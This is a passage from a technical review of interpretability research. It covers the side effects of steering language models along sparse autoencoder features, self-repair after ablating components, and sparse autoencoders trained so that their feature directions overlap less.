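Each test passage was 48 tokens of Wikipedia text. The feature was strongly active in some passages and weak or absent in others, and some passages were chosen at random. Duan added the feature's direction once to the residual stream at the last token and compared the result with an ordinary run, using a second SAE one to four layers later to measure the changes in a fixed panel of frequently active features (1,024 for Llama).

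Duan scored each feature in two ways. Stability measures whether the push changes the output in the same way in different passages. If Δℓ is the list of changes in the logits for one passage, then

stability = average of |cos(Δℓ, mean Δℓ)|

over the passages. It is 1 if every change lies along the same line. A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so opposite changes count against the feature.

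Collateral spread is the average number of panel features whose values change by more than 0.05. A stronger push moves more features, so Duan also divides this number by the average length of Δℓ to get the collateral per unit of effect.

In a follow-up test on new passages, a push moved about 12 to 15 panel features past the threshold in GPT-2-small and roughly three in Llama. The pushes hardly changed what the models predicted. In the three smaller models, the average KL divergence between predictions with and without the push was about 0.007 nats or less. The results are therefore better evidence of how a small disturbance spreads than of the damage from steering at full strength.

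### The first-order prediction

Let uⱼ(h) be the value of later feature j when the earlier activation vector is h. Adding α times a direction d changes entry k of the vector by αdₖ. For a small push, uⱼ changes by this amount times its rate of change with respect to that entry, summed over all the entries:

change in uⱼ ≈ α (gⱼ·d)

The vector gⱼ, called the sensitivity of feature j, lists those rates of change. A push of size α in direction d therefore changes a later feature j by α(gⱼ·d). With α = 1, feature j counts as collateral if gⱼ·d is above 0.05 or below −0.05.

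The layers in between add their own output, F(h), to the residual stream. If feature j is active and its SAE reads it along the direction rⱼ, the change splits into two parts:

change in uⱼ ≈ α rⱼ·d + α rⱼ·(J d)

Here J d is the rate at which F changes as h moves along d. The first part is the crosstalk from overlapping directions. The second part passes through the attention and neurons of the intermediate layers, so the overlap between d and rⱼ does not determine it. The second part also depends on h, so the same push can have different effects in different passages.

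The threshold of 0.05 is harder to exceed in a larger model. If the sensitivities were random unit vectors, about 17 percent of them would exceed it in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions, but only about 0.14 percent would in Llama's 4,096. Comparing raw counts between models is therefore not very informative.

### How well geometry predicted the side effects

Duan fitted a linear model to four fifths of the features at a time and used it to predict the collateral counts of the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured counts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. "Geometry" covers the lengths of the feature's reading and writing directions in the SAE, the angle between them, and crowding. Crowding is the average overlap (ignoring sign) with the nearest other directions in the dictionary.

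| Properties used for prediction | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the feature is active | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect on output words | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Side effects are partly predictable, but from different properties in each model. In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor was crowding, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of features disturbed. In Pythia, it was the feature's direct effect on output words, at 0.39. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder's reading direction and signed stability (0.35), rather than the number of features disturbed.

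Crowding is the geometric property most closely tied to crosstalk. On its own, it predicted collateral counts with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2-small, 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia. If overlap between directions were the main cause of side effects in all these models, one would expect crowding to predict them in Pythia too.

The high figure for geometry in Llama also needs care, because Llama's dictionary directions differ in length, so adding each of them once pushes some features harder than others. Direction length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect on the output. When Duan predicted collateral per unit of effect instead of the raw count, the correlation for geometry fell from 0.54 to 0.27.

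The predictions were still somewhat useful. Among new GPT-2-small features, those predicted from their geometry to be clean disturbed 12.1 later features on average, compared with 15.1 for those predicted to be messy. In Llama, features chosen using the full set of predictors had 26 percent less collateral per unit of effect. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Duan repeated the test with a dictionary four times as large.

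### Leakage and legitimate use

Pushing "French" adds crosstalk to "legal text", which may then change later features that depend on "legal text". Later features can also change because the model calculates them from the pushed feature. For example, if "an accented letter comes next" rises after a push on "French", that is part of the model's normal computation.

Duan's count includes both. It does not exclude the later dictionary's own entry for the pushed feature either, and that entry ought to rise.

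*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) contains a clear example of legitimate use. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Pushing this feature hardly changed its own activity in the text the model then wrote, but it raised the activity of features for the digits of years. This is a normal consequence of the feature, since a year often follows a date of this kind. The largest change was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45 percent of tokens, and the example does not explain that change.

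Both parts of the first-order formula mix crosstalk with the model's use of the feature. The direct part includes the later entry for "French" as well as crosstalk onto "legal text". The part that passes through the intermediate layers includes proper calculations as well as crosstalk that a neuron has picked up and passed on. In SAEs that keep only the k largest values, a feature can also drop to zero merely because another has overtaken it.

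Duan's predictors do not settle whether these changes are leakage. The result for crowding in GPT-2-small fits leakage. The best predictor in Pythia was the strength of a feature's direct effect on output words, but features with a strong effect may simply have more later features that depend on them.

### A control that would tell them apart

Duan compared the features marked as clean or messy with randomly chosen features. This comparison tests whether the selection worked, but every push in it follows a feature direction.

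Pushing the model equally far in a random direction helps test whether an effect is specific to the feature. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that pushing a Qwen model from English towards Chinese produced text in which 99.4 percent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random push of the same length. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the push and not just its size. But a random direction does not have the same close neighbors as the feature, so it cannot reproduce the leakage onto them.

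To reproduce the leakage, a researcher could build a control direction that has the same overlaps with the feature's neighbors as the feature does but is otherwise random. If French and legal text overlap by 0.17, the control would also overlap with legal text by 0.17, but with French by only 0.17², or about 0.03. If a later feature rises equally under both pushes, it is responding to leakage through legal text. If it rises only under the French push, it depends on French itself or on a neighbor missing from the dictionary. The control does not work if the pushed feature lies almost entirely within the space its neighbors span, because the two directions are then nearly the same.

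Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a wider range of controls in a related experiment. They turned the activation vector at an early layer by a given angle and measured how much a late layer changed. Their controls included random directions and directions made by averaging the differences between 30 random pairs of real activation vectors. An averaged direction resembles the model's usual activations but has no shared meaning.

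Their results suggest that later layers suppress some leakage. The models resisted small disturbances in general, but responded more to a push along one candidate feature than to an equally large push split between two. In their formula, the response to a push with components x₁ and x₂ along two feature directions depends on

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities to the two directions. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length matters. A larger p makes a split push less effective. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p of about 2.3 for directions such as gender and sentiment across six models, somewhat smaller values above 2 for SAE directions, and about 2 for random ones.

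The preference for single features is slight. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features needs to be only about 5 percent longer than either feature alone to have the same effect. This mechanism would not remove most of the leakage.

### Pushing unrelated features that overlap

Another way to isolate leakage is to study pairs of features where one seems unlikely to influence the other for a legitimate reason. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for pairs of SAE features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions overlapped. They pushed one feature and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards words associated with the other.

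The shift was larger for pairs of features with more overlap, even after Gong and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the descriptions. This is more direct evidence of leakage than Duan's counts, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-2-small than in Pythia. Gong and colleagues adjusted the strength of each push, up to 20 in either direction, so the results do not show how much leakage a push of ordinary size would cause.

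Overlap between the features did not explain all their results. In a second experiment, they took a word that strongly activates the interfering feature and pushed along the word's gradient, the direction that affects it most. The effects were roughly ten times as large but depended much less on overlap. Pushing along the target feature's gradient worked less well than pushing along the interfering feature's.

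Gong and colleagues then took pairs that interfere in both small models and tested them in larger ones, without editing activations. They prefixed a prompt with short texts that activate the interfering feature. The table shows how often this brought a word of the target type into the 30 most likely next tokens, compared with random texts.

| Target | Llama-3.1-8B: interfering / random | Gemma-2-9B: interfering / random | Llama-3.1-70B: interfering / random |
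|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Numbers | 31.9% / 30.6% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 8.9% / 7.1% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |

Some interference transfers, but the gains are at most 6 percentage points, and several other types of target showed no clear transfer. For numbers, texts from weakly overlapping features did slightly better than those from strongly overlapping ones in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which is hard to explain if the overlap itself transfers.

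The transfer also raises doubts about whether the features are unrelated. Separately trained networks tend to arrange correlated features in similar ways, so a pair that overlaps in two language models may be correlated in the text that both models learned from.

Gong and colleagues had two language models judge whether the features in 459,229 shared pairs were plausibly connected. At least one judge found a connection in 27.7 percent of the pairs. In a separate test, a model compared two pairs whose descriptions were equally similar. Only one pair had a large overlap, and the model chose it as the more related pair 64.3 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Both judges had rejected a pair linking Beethoven with frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest the composer's deafness as the connection. A short description of a feature can easily miss an association like this,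 so some of the apparent leakage may be useful to the model.

### Crowded features need a smaller push

Overlap between features can also affect how well steering works. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push along a feature that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, features in more crowded neighborhoods tended to need smaller pushes (rank correlation −0.55). The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, between −0.19 and −0.22. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could reach the target at all, and more crowded features were more likely to fail.

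In the 65,536-entry dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the features that Khan and colleagues tested had an average overlap of 0.32 with their 50 nearest neighbors, far more than the roughly 0.07 expected for random directions. The total overlap in a dictionary may be close to its theoretical minimum while a feature's nearest neighbors still receive a good deal of crosstalk.

Khan and colleagues propose that pushing a feature also raises the neighbors it overlaps with, so a small push is enough to cause refusal if several of those neighbors also promote it. In support of this, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. But a feature's neighbors point roughly the same way as the feature does, so the easily steered features may simply point more towards refusal themselves. Comparing features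 that are equally aligned with refusal but have different neighbors would help decide between these explanations.

If the recruiting explanation is right, a successful steering experiment may reveal little about the feature it was meant to test, because neighboring features produced part of the effect. Crowded features might disturb more features for a given push, but they also need a smaller push, so their side effects would not necessarily be worse in practice. Khan and colleagues measured effects only on refusal.

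### One feature, many output directions

Even a feature with no leakage can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the logits changed. Removing a feature always changes the activations along that feature's direction at the layer where it is removed, but the resulting change at the output can point in almost any direction.

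The study covered two kinds of features in three SAEs. Some help the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. Others are active when the model follows a pattern in the prompt, such as by copying an earlier word. Among 10,632 factual features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one output direction. Another 19 percent showed some other low-dimensional pattern, usually with several output directions. Of 239 features selected for their role in prompt-based tasks, three had effects in one consistent direction and three had effects confined to a few directions.

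These features can still be important. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. Their effects vary because their role depends on the context. For example, a feature that helps to copy a word should support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Low stability in Duan's sense is therefore poor evidence of crosstalk. Duan's signed stability scores for Gemma-2-2B were about 0.1 or less in the follow-up test, as we would expect if many of its features work this way. The exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Hoang and colleagues used strict criteria and studied only one layer of one model, and more than half of the features fitted none of their categories. Removing a feature can also cause other parts of a model to compensate, whereas a push in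 the opposite direction may not.

### Side effects and lost accuracy

Most of these experiments count or describe changes without asking whether they do any harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, compare a measure of collateral change with a model's accuracy on unrelated tasks. For a change Δh in the activation vector, they define the damage as the average squared shift along the directions f of all the other features:

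damage = E[(f·Δh)²] = Δhᵀ Σ Δh

Σ is a matrix that summarizes how the feature directions are distributed. If they are spread evenly, a push of a given length does the same damage in every direction. If they are clustered, pushing towards a cluster does more damage. Since nobody has a complete list of features, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from ordinary activation vectors. By this estimate, a push does more damage in directions where the model's activations are usually large.

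Across six benchmarks, this damage score correlated with the accuracy of a steered 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more strongly than −0.9. Side effects of full-strength steering can evidently be large enough to matter. The correlation does not show that overlap causes the drop in accuracy, because a stronger push would raise the damage score and lower accuracy whatever the cause.

Comparing methods at equal steering success is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the change that reaches a given alignment with the target direction at the lowest damage score. At the same success rate, their method kept accuracy up to 20 percent higher than simply adding the direction did, so the path matters as well as the strength of the push. Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear model to the measured effects of 50,000 pushes and used it to find directions that raise the target feature with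 fewer side effects. Across nine topics, these directions had an average score of 0.36 for staying on topic and remaining coherent, compared with 0.13 for the SAE's own directions. Miller and colleagues instead train the features themselves to overlap less.

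## When other parts compensate for what was removed

Removing a feature can leave the output almost unchanged even if the feature contributed a lot to it, because later parts of the network may compensate for some of the lost contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. It does not require overlapping directions, so it could happen even if all the network's features were orthogonal.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of the right name, Mary, minus the logit of John. Certain attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, raise this score by finding the right name earlier in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten of these heads in the language model Pythia-410M by crudely rounding their weights to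 4 bits. The heads' own contribution to the score fell by 1.70, but the total score fell by only 0.54.

### A contribution of 2 that costs 0.6 to remove

The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the model's output if every other component kept the same output as before. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can estimate this effect from the removed component's output alone. The total effect is the change in the model's output when later components can respond to the removal.

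In a hypothetical network, component A adds 2 to the score. A later suppressor reads A's signal and subtracts 0.9. A backup component adds 0.2 while A is working and 0.7 when it is missing. Freezing a component means holding its output at the value it had in the intact network.

| | Intact | A removed | A removed, backup frozen | A removed, backup and suppressor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
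| Suppressor | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Backup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Score | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The direct effect of removing A is a loss of 2 and the total effect is a loss of 0.6, so compensation restores 1.4. The backup supplies 0.5 of this by contributing more than before. The other 0.9 comes from the suppressor, which was canceling that much of A's contribution in the intact network and now has nothing to cancel. A researcher could therefore reasonably say that A's net contribution was only 1.1.

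### Larger models restored less

Gupta and colleagues removed name-finding heads from six Pythia models until the lost contribution was about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the test with the main backup heads frozen, and again with the suppression heads also frozen. A negative fall means the score rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in score | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with both frozen |
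|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly improved the score. In the three largest, the score fell by between half and two thirds of what the heads had contributed. Freezing shows that later heads kept the score higher than it would otherwise have been in every model. With both groups frozen, the 2.8B model's score fell by twice the removed heads' contribution, so other parts must have done worse without those heads, and compensation had hidden that damage too.

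Small models have more suppression to release. The suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the right answer in their middle layers and then correct it. This explanation is tentative because the overshoot disappears when the answer is scored differently. All the tests use one kind of sentence, but in a second model family, OPT, larger models also restored less when the heads' weights were rounded.

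### Released opposition or a backup that switches on

A single deletion cannot show whether a component switches on only when something is removed or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied a signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

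Each statement had a twin that differed in a single asserted fact. If such a neuron has the value a on the statement and a′ on its twin, Ahmad and colleagues set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

This leaves the neuron unchanged at λ = 1, removes the difference between true and false at λ = 0, and gives the neuron its twin's value at λ = −1. The contribution of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

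contribution of r ≈ cᵣ + γᵣλ

If a backup switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakened. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γᵣ reliably different from zero. For 52 of those 68, the slope was negative, so they helped the right answer more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that was already there.

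The lines also predicted the results at two values of λ that were not used to fit them. Both values lay between fitted ones, so the test shows that the response was smooth, but not that it was exactly linear. The study covers one true-or-false task, and its components were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe something closer to a backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads for the name task lowers the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The two accounts are compatible, since the backups were already contributing before the removal and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested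 ten heads from the same circuit, and the seven that fit a straight line all had negative slopes.

A completely dormant backup would be harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues prove that it can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measure taken one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much larger the effect is when the main heads are missing. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

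### The Hydra effect and normalization

Researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named the phenomenon after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing a whole layer's output with its output on other prompts. At most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break later ones.

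Two changes explained the difference. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss. The model compensated this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. In an earlier proposal, dropout was the cause of such compensation.

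Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common but irregular. The rest of the model could compensate almost fully for a head's removal on one token and hardly at all on the next, and it sometimes overcompensated. Much of the repair often came from a few neurons weakening their usual suppression, but the neurons involved varied between prompts.

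Rushing and Nanda also found a cause that involves no change in any head or neuron. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides its final activation vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector. If S falls to S′, the change in a token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.21, because dividing by a smaller number scales up the remaining 14.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but treat the figure as a rough indication. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked.

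It is unclear why networks compensate, since nobody removes their parts in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the current state is a provisional answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors, so a later layer does a job that an earlier one has left undone. They also point out evidence against this. For example, networks do not seem to compensate when certain basic heads are removed.

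### Deleting a single feature

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the Hydra effect occurs in features as well as layers. The evidence so far mostly concerns redundancy, where several features already carry the same information before any is removed. Removing one then changes little, even if no later component responds.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features linked to the assistant and to role-played characters in the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behavior they had already linked it to. They suggest that other features in the dictionary carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from other tokens. They give no figures for this check and did not test either explanation.

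Danilov and colleagues steered the features instead of removing them, because adding a signal works even when other features carry the same one. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Depending on the layer, 40 to 72 percent of random directions also passed their test for consistent effects, though none of these made the model behave more like the assistant.

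Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose features whose role is unusually easy to check because each is associated with one token. Deleting such a feature should make the model less likely to predict that token. They subtracted these features one at a time in 208 layers, counting each combination of model and dictionary separately. In 178 of these layers, this lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting comparable features did.

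Most of the effects were small. For nouns, the largest group, the logit fell by an average of 0.063, which lowers the probability of an unlikely token by about 6 percent. Only 13 percent of noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

Cho and colleagues also estimated the token's rank among all possible tokens from the activation vector at the layer of the deletion. The rank number at most doubled for 96 to 98 percent of features with the LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62 to 71 percent with GemmaScope dictionaries on two Gemma-2 models. They call this recovery, but no later layer has run yet, so it cannot be self-repair. Either other features still supported the token or the deleted feature had added little. The models differed as well as the dictionaries, so the dictionaries may not explain the whole gap. However, two dictionaries for the same model, Gemma-3-1B, also gave different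 results, 91 and 68 percent.

Deletions in early layers changed the final logit much less than deletions in late layers. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the logit fell by an average of 0.020 for deletions in the first quarter of layers and 0.262 for those in the last quarter. After an early deletion, more layers remain that could compensate, but those layers may also no longer use the token's identity. Cho and colleagues did not freeze later layers, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

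### What a small or large effect means

A small total effect may mean that the network does not use a feature, but it may also mean that other features carry the same information, that later components made up for the loss, or that a suppressor was already canceling the feature's contribution. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often tolerable, because partial repair rarely changes which components look important. The smallest Pythia models are an exception, since ablation would make heads that supply 0.8 logits look useless or slightly harmful.

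A large effect also doesn't show that a feature acted alone. Suppose that a network adds 2 to the score only if features A and B are both present. Removing either one lowers the score by 2, so their separate effects add up to 4, although removing both lowers the score by only 2. If either feature is enough by itself, removing one doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 2.

Removing features together can help tell these cases apart. The combined damage is more than the sum of the separate effects when features stand in for each other, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and less when they depend on each other. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a ratio of combined damage to summed separate effects below one for pairs of related features in a biological model, with a median of 0.74. The title describes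 this as redundancy, but one would also expect this ratio from features that act through the same later step.

### Telling compensation from crosstalk

Crosstalk can look like compensation. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, deleting one feature made the other two seem to compensate, but only because the deletion removed negative crosstalk.

Removing a feature changes the crosstalk in the activation vector immediately, by an amount determined by the feature's value and its overlaps with other features. Compensation appears only after later components have run, and freezing those components at the outputs they had before the removal prevents it. The final normalization needs freezing too. When Gong, Lu and colleagues froze normalization throughout the model, their method found the backup heads more reliably, so rescaling had not caused the backup response.

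Freezing shows which later components changed the result, but not what they were responding to. A component might respond to the missing feature itself or to a neighboring feature's readout that shifted because of crosstalk. A control direction with the same overlaps as the feature, as described for steering, can help distinguish these two cases.

Another test removes a signal from the input of only one later component. When Gupta and colleagues removed the name-finding heads' signal this way, the suppression heads suppressed less, but the backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, not directly to the missing signal.

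A partly frozen network is in a state that no real input would produce, so its behavior can be misleading. In the 1.4B model, freezing the backups also reduced the contribution that the ablation removed, from 0.76 to 0.71 logits. The method is also less informative about early components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect on the output but large total effects, because they act through later layers. Freezing everything after such a layer would make it look unimportant, even though the model depends on it.

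## Training features to overlap less

Overlap can make features hard to change one at a time, so researchers can try to reduce it during training. They can penalize overlap between feature directions, or force most of a network's weights to zero so that features have fewer ways to affect each other. Both methods produce more separate features, but these may not be the ones the original network used.

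### A language model built around its dictionary

Miller and colleagues started with a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, whose 65,536 directions served as the example in the calculations of unavoidable overlap. They trained it further on math word problems to minimize

reconstruction error + λ × sum of squared overlaps

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, they calculated the penalty at each step on a random sample of 1,024 directions.

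They then froze the directions, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the language model's attention weights and the autoencoder's encoder. Everything the later layers receive passes through the autoencoder, which represents each token with 20 of the directions.

Miller and colleagues trained one model at each of four penalty strengths (λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴). Stronger penalties led to less overlap between features, and none of them significantly changed the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

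The penalty cannot make the whole dictionary orthogonal, because the Welch floor applies to the full set. Any one sample of 1,024 directions could be orthogonal, since the space has 2,304 dimensions, but when the full set is at that floor, the squared overlaps within a sample add up to about 219 on average. A given pair of directions appears in the same sample only about once every 4,096 steps.

The model with the strongest penalty used about two thirds as many features as the model with no penalty. Using fewer features reduces crosstalk by itself. For example, dropping a third of 65,536 directions lowers the minimum sum of squared overlaps for an average feature from 27.4 to 18. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from using fewer features.

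### A bound on the side effects of a push

The bound mentioned earlier, which Miller and colleagues prove, limits how far an intervention's effect can be from the ideal. They compare two versions of their simplified model, both of which use the same matrix, A, to compute logits. The ideal version applies A to the exact feature values, f, while the actual version applies it to the simple readouts of those features, which include crosstalk.

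After raising one feature by δ, they measure the squared distance between the two lists of output probabilities. Averaged over inputs and over the choice of feature,

squared distance ≤ ½‖A‖² E[‖(G − I)f‖²] + ½‖A‖² δ²S

G is the Gram matrix of overlaps, and it would equal the identity matrix I if every overlap were zero. (G − I)f is therefore the crosstalk on each readout before the push. The first term covers errors already present, and the second covers the crosstalk that the push adds. S is the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over features. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, so it limits how much a given amount of crosstalk can change the logits.

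The factor of ½ is the product of ¼ and 2. Turning logits into probabilities at least halves the length of any difference, so the squared length falls to at most ¼ of its original value. Splitting the square of a sum into two separate terms then introduces a factor of 2.

If K features are active at a time, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the bound becomes

½‖A‖² S (Kσ² + δ²)

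For the Gemma dictionary, S is at least 27.4. With 20 active features, a variance of 1 and a push of 1, the bound is at least 288‖A‖². The squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.083, and then raising a feature by 1 would hardly change the logits. About 95 percent of the bound comes from crosstalk that existed before the push.

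The theorem therefore does not predict how much an intervention in Gemma should improve. The simplified model also has no threshold, and a threshold removed nearly all the error in the earlier comparison of readouts. In a simulation with 12 features in eight dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that the actual error fell as the overlap decreased, although the bound was loose.

### Swapping names in math problems

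For their main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that respond to men's first names, such as Mike and Jason. Whenever one name's feature was active, they set it to zero and added another name's direction with a value of 200. They tried every ordered pair of names on 30 math problems, which gave 3,960 cases.

With the strongest penalty, the inserted name appeared in 74.9 percent of outputs, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. The original name almost always disappeared, whatever the penalty. In this test, reducing overlap helped with adding a feature but made little difference to removing one.

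In a separate example, replacing Mike with a feature for aquariums made the model write about "Aquaman" instead. The model still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year.

Arithmetic accuracy was similar at every strength, but this is weak evidence that the swaps did not affect other features. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the answers to these problems do not depend on the person's name, so a swap could change many features related to people without changing the answer.

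They also measured side effects more directly. One measure is the share of the original output that still appears, in the same order, after the swap. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the two outputs, which is zero if the model uses every feature equally often in both. The table includes smaller tests in which they swapped animals and locations.

| Penalty (λ) | Text preserved, names | Divergence, names | Divergence, animals | Divergence, locations |
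|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 | 0.259 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74.6% | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 73.0% | 0.235 | 0.229 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.3% | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.182 |

For names, the strongest penalty reduced the divergence by only about 4 percent, and the two weaker penalties increased it. Some divergence is expected, because a successful swap has to change some features. The inserted name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty, even when the divergence rose, so fewer side effects overall cannot fully explain why insertion improved.

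A narrower explanation is that the penalty separated the names from each other. If Mike and Jason had an overlap of 0.5, inserting Mike with a value of 200 would also raise the readout of Jason by 100, and later layers might confuse the two. Comparing pairs of names with different overlaps in the same model would test this. It would also avoid a weakness of the main comparison, since two models can differ by chance even when trained with the same penalty.

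The insertion result did hold in a second language model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a dictionary of 14,336 directions. Stronger penalties again made the inserted name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the original name more reliably.

### Penalizing overlap without changing the model

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) added an overlap penalty to a sparse autoencoder but left the language model unchanged. The penalty was meant to correct two common faults in dictionaries, both of which tend to create overlapping entries. In feature absorption, an entry for "starts with E" fails to respond to "elephant" because the entry for "elephant" has absorbed that information. In feature composition, a dictionary has a single entry for "red square" instead of separate ones for "red" and "square".

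At each training step, their method randomly divides the 65,536 directions into eight groups. It finds each direction's closest neighbor within its group and penalizes the square of the overlap between the two. Miller and colleagues call their own penalty global by comparison, because it applies to all overlaps, not just the largest. But a given pair lands in the same group on about one step in eight, far more often than it appears in one of Miller and colleagues' samples.

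The table compares three dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, each using about 70 features at a time. The Matryoshka autoencoder is a different design that learns broad features first and more specific ones later. The composition score measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild a dictionary's directions from shared parts.

| | Standard | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
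| Average overlap with nearest neighbor | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Variance explained | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
| Absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Composition score | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Score for removing unwanted correlations | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.385 |

The penalty brought nearest-neighbor overlap close to that of random directions (about 0.09) with little loss of accuracy, and it reduced both faults. But lower overlap does not always mean more useful features. The Matryoshka dictionary had less absorption and was better at removing unwanted correlations, such as the link between gender and profession, even though its directions overlapped slightly more.

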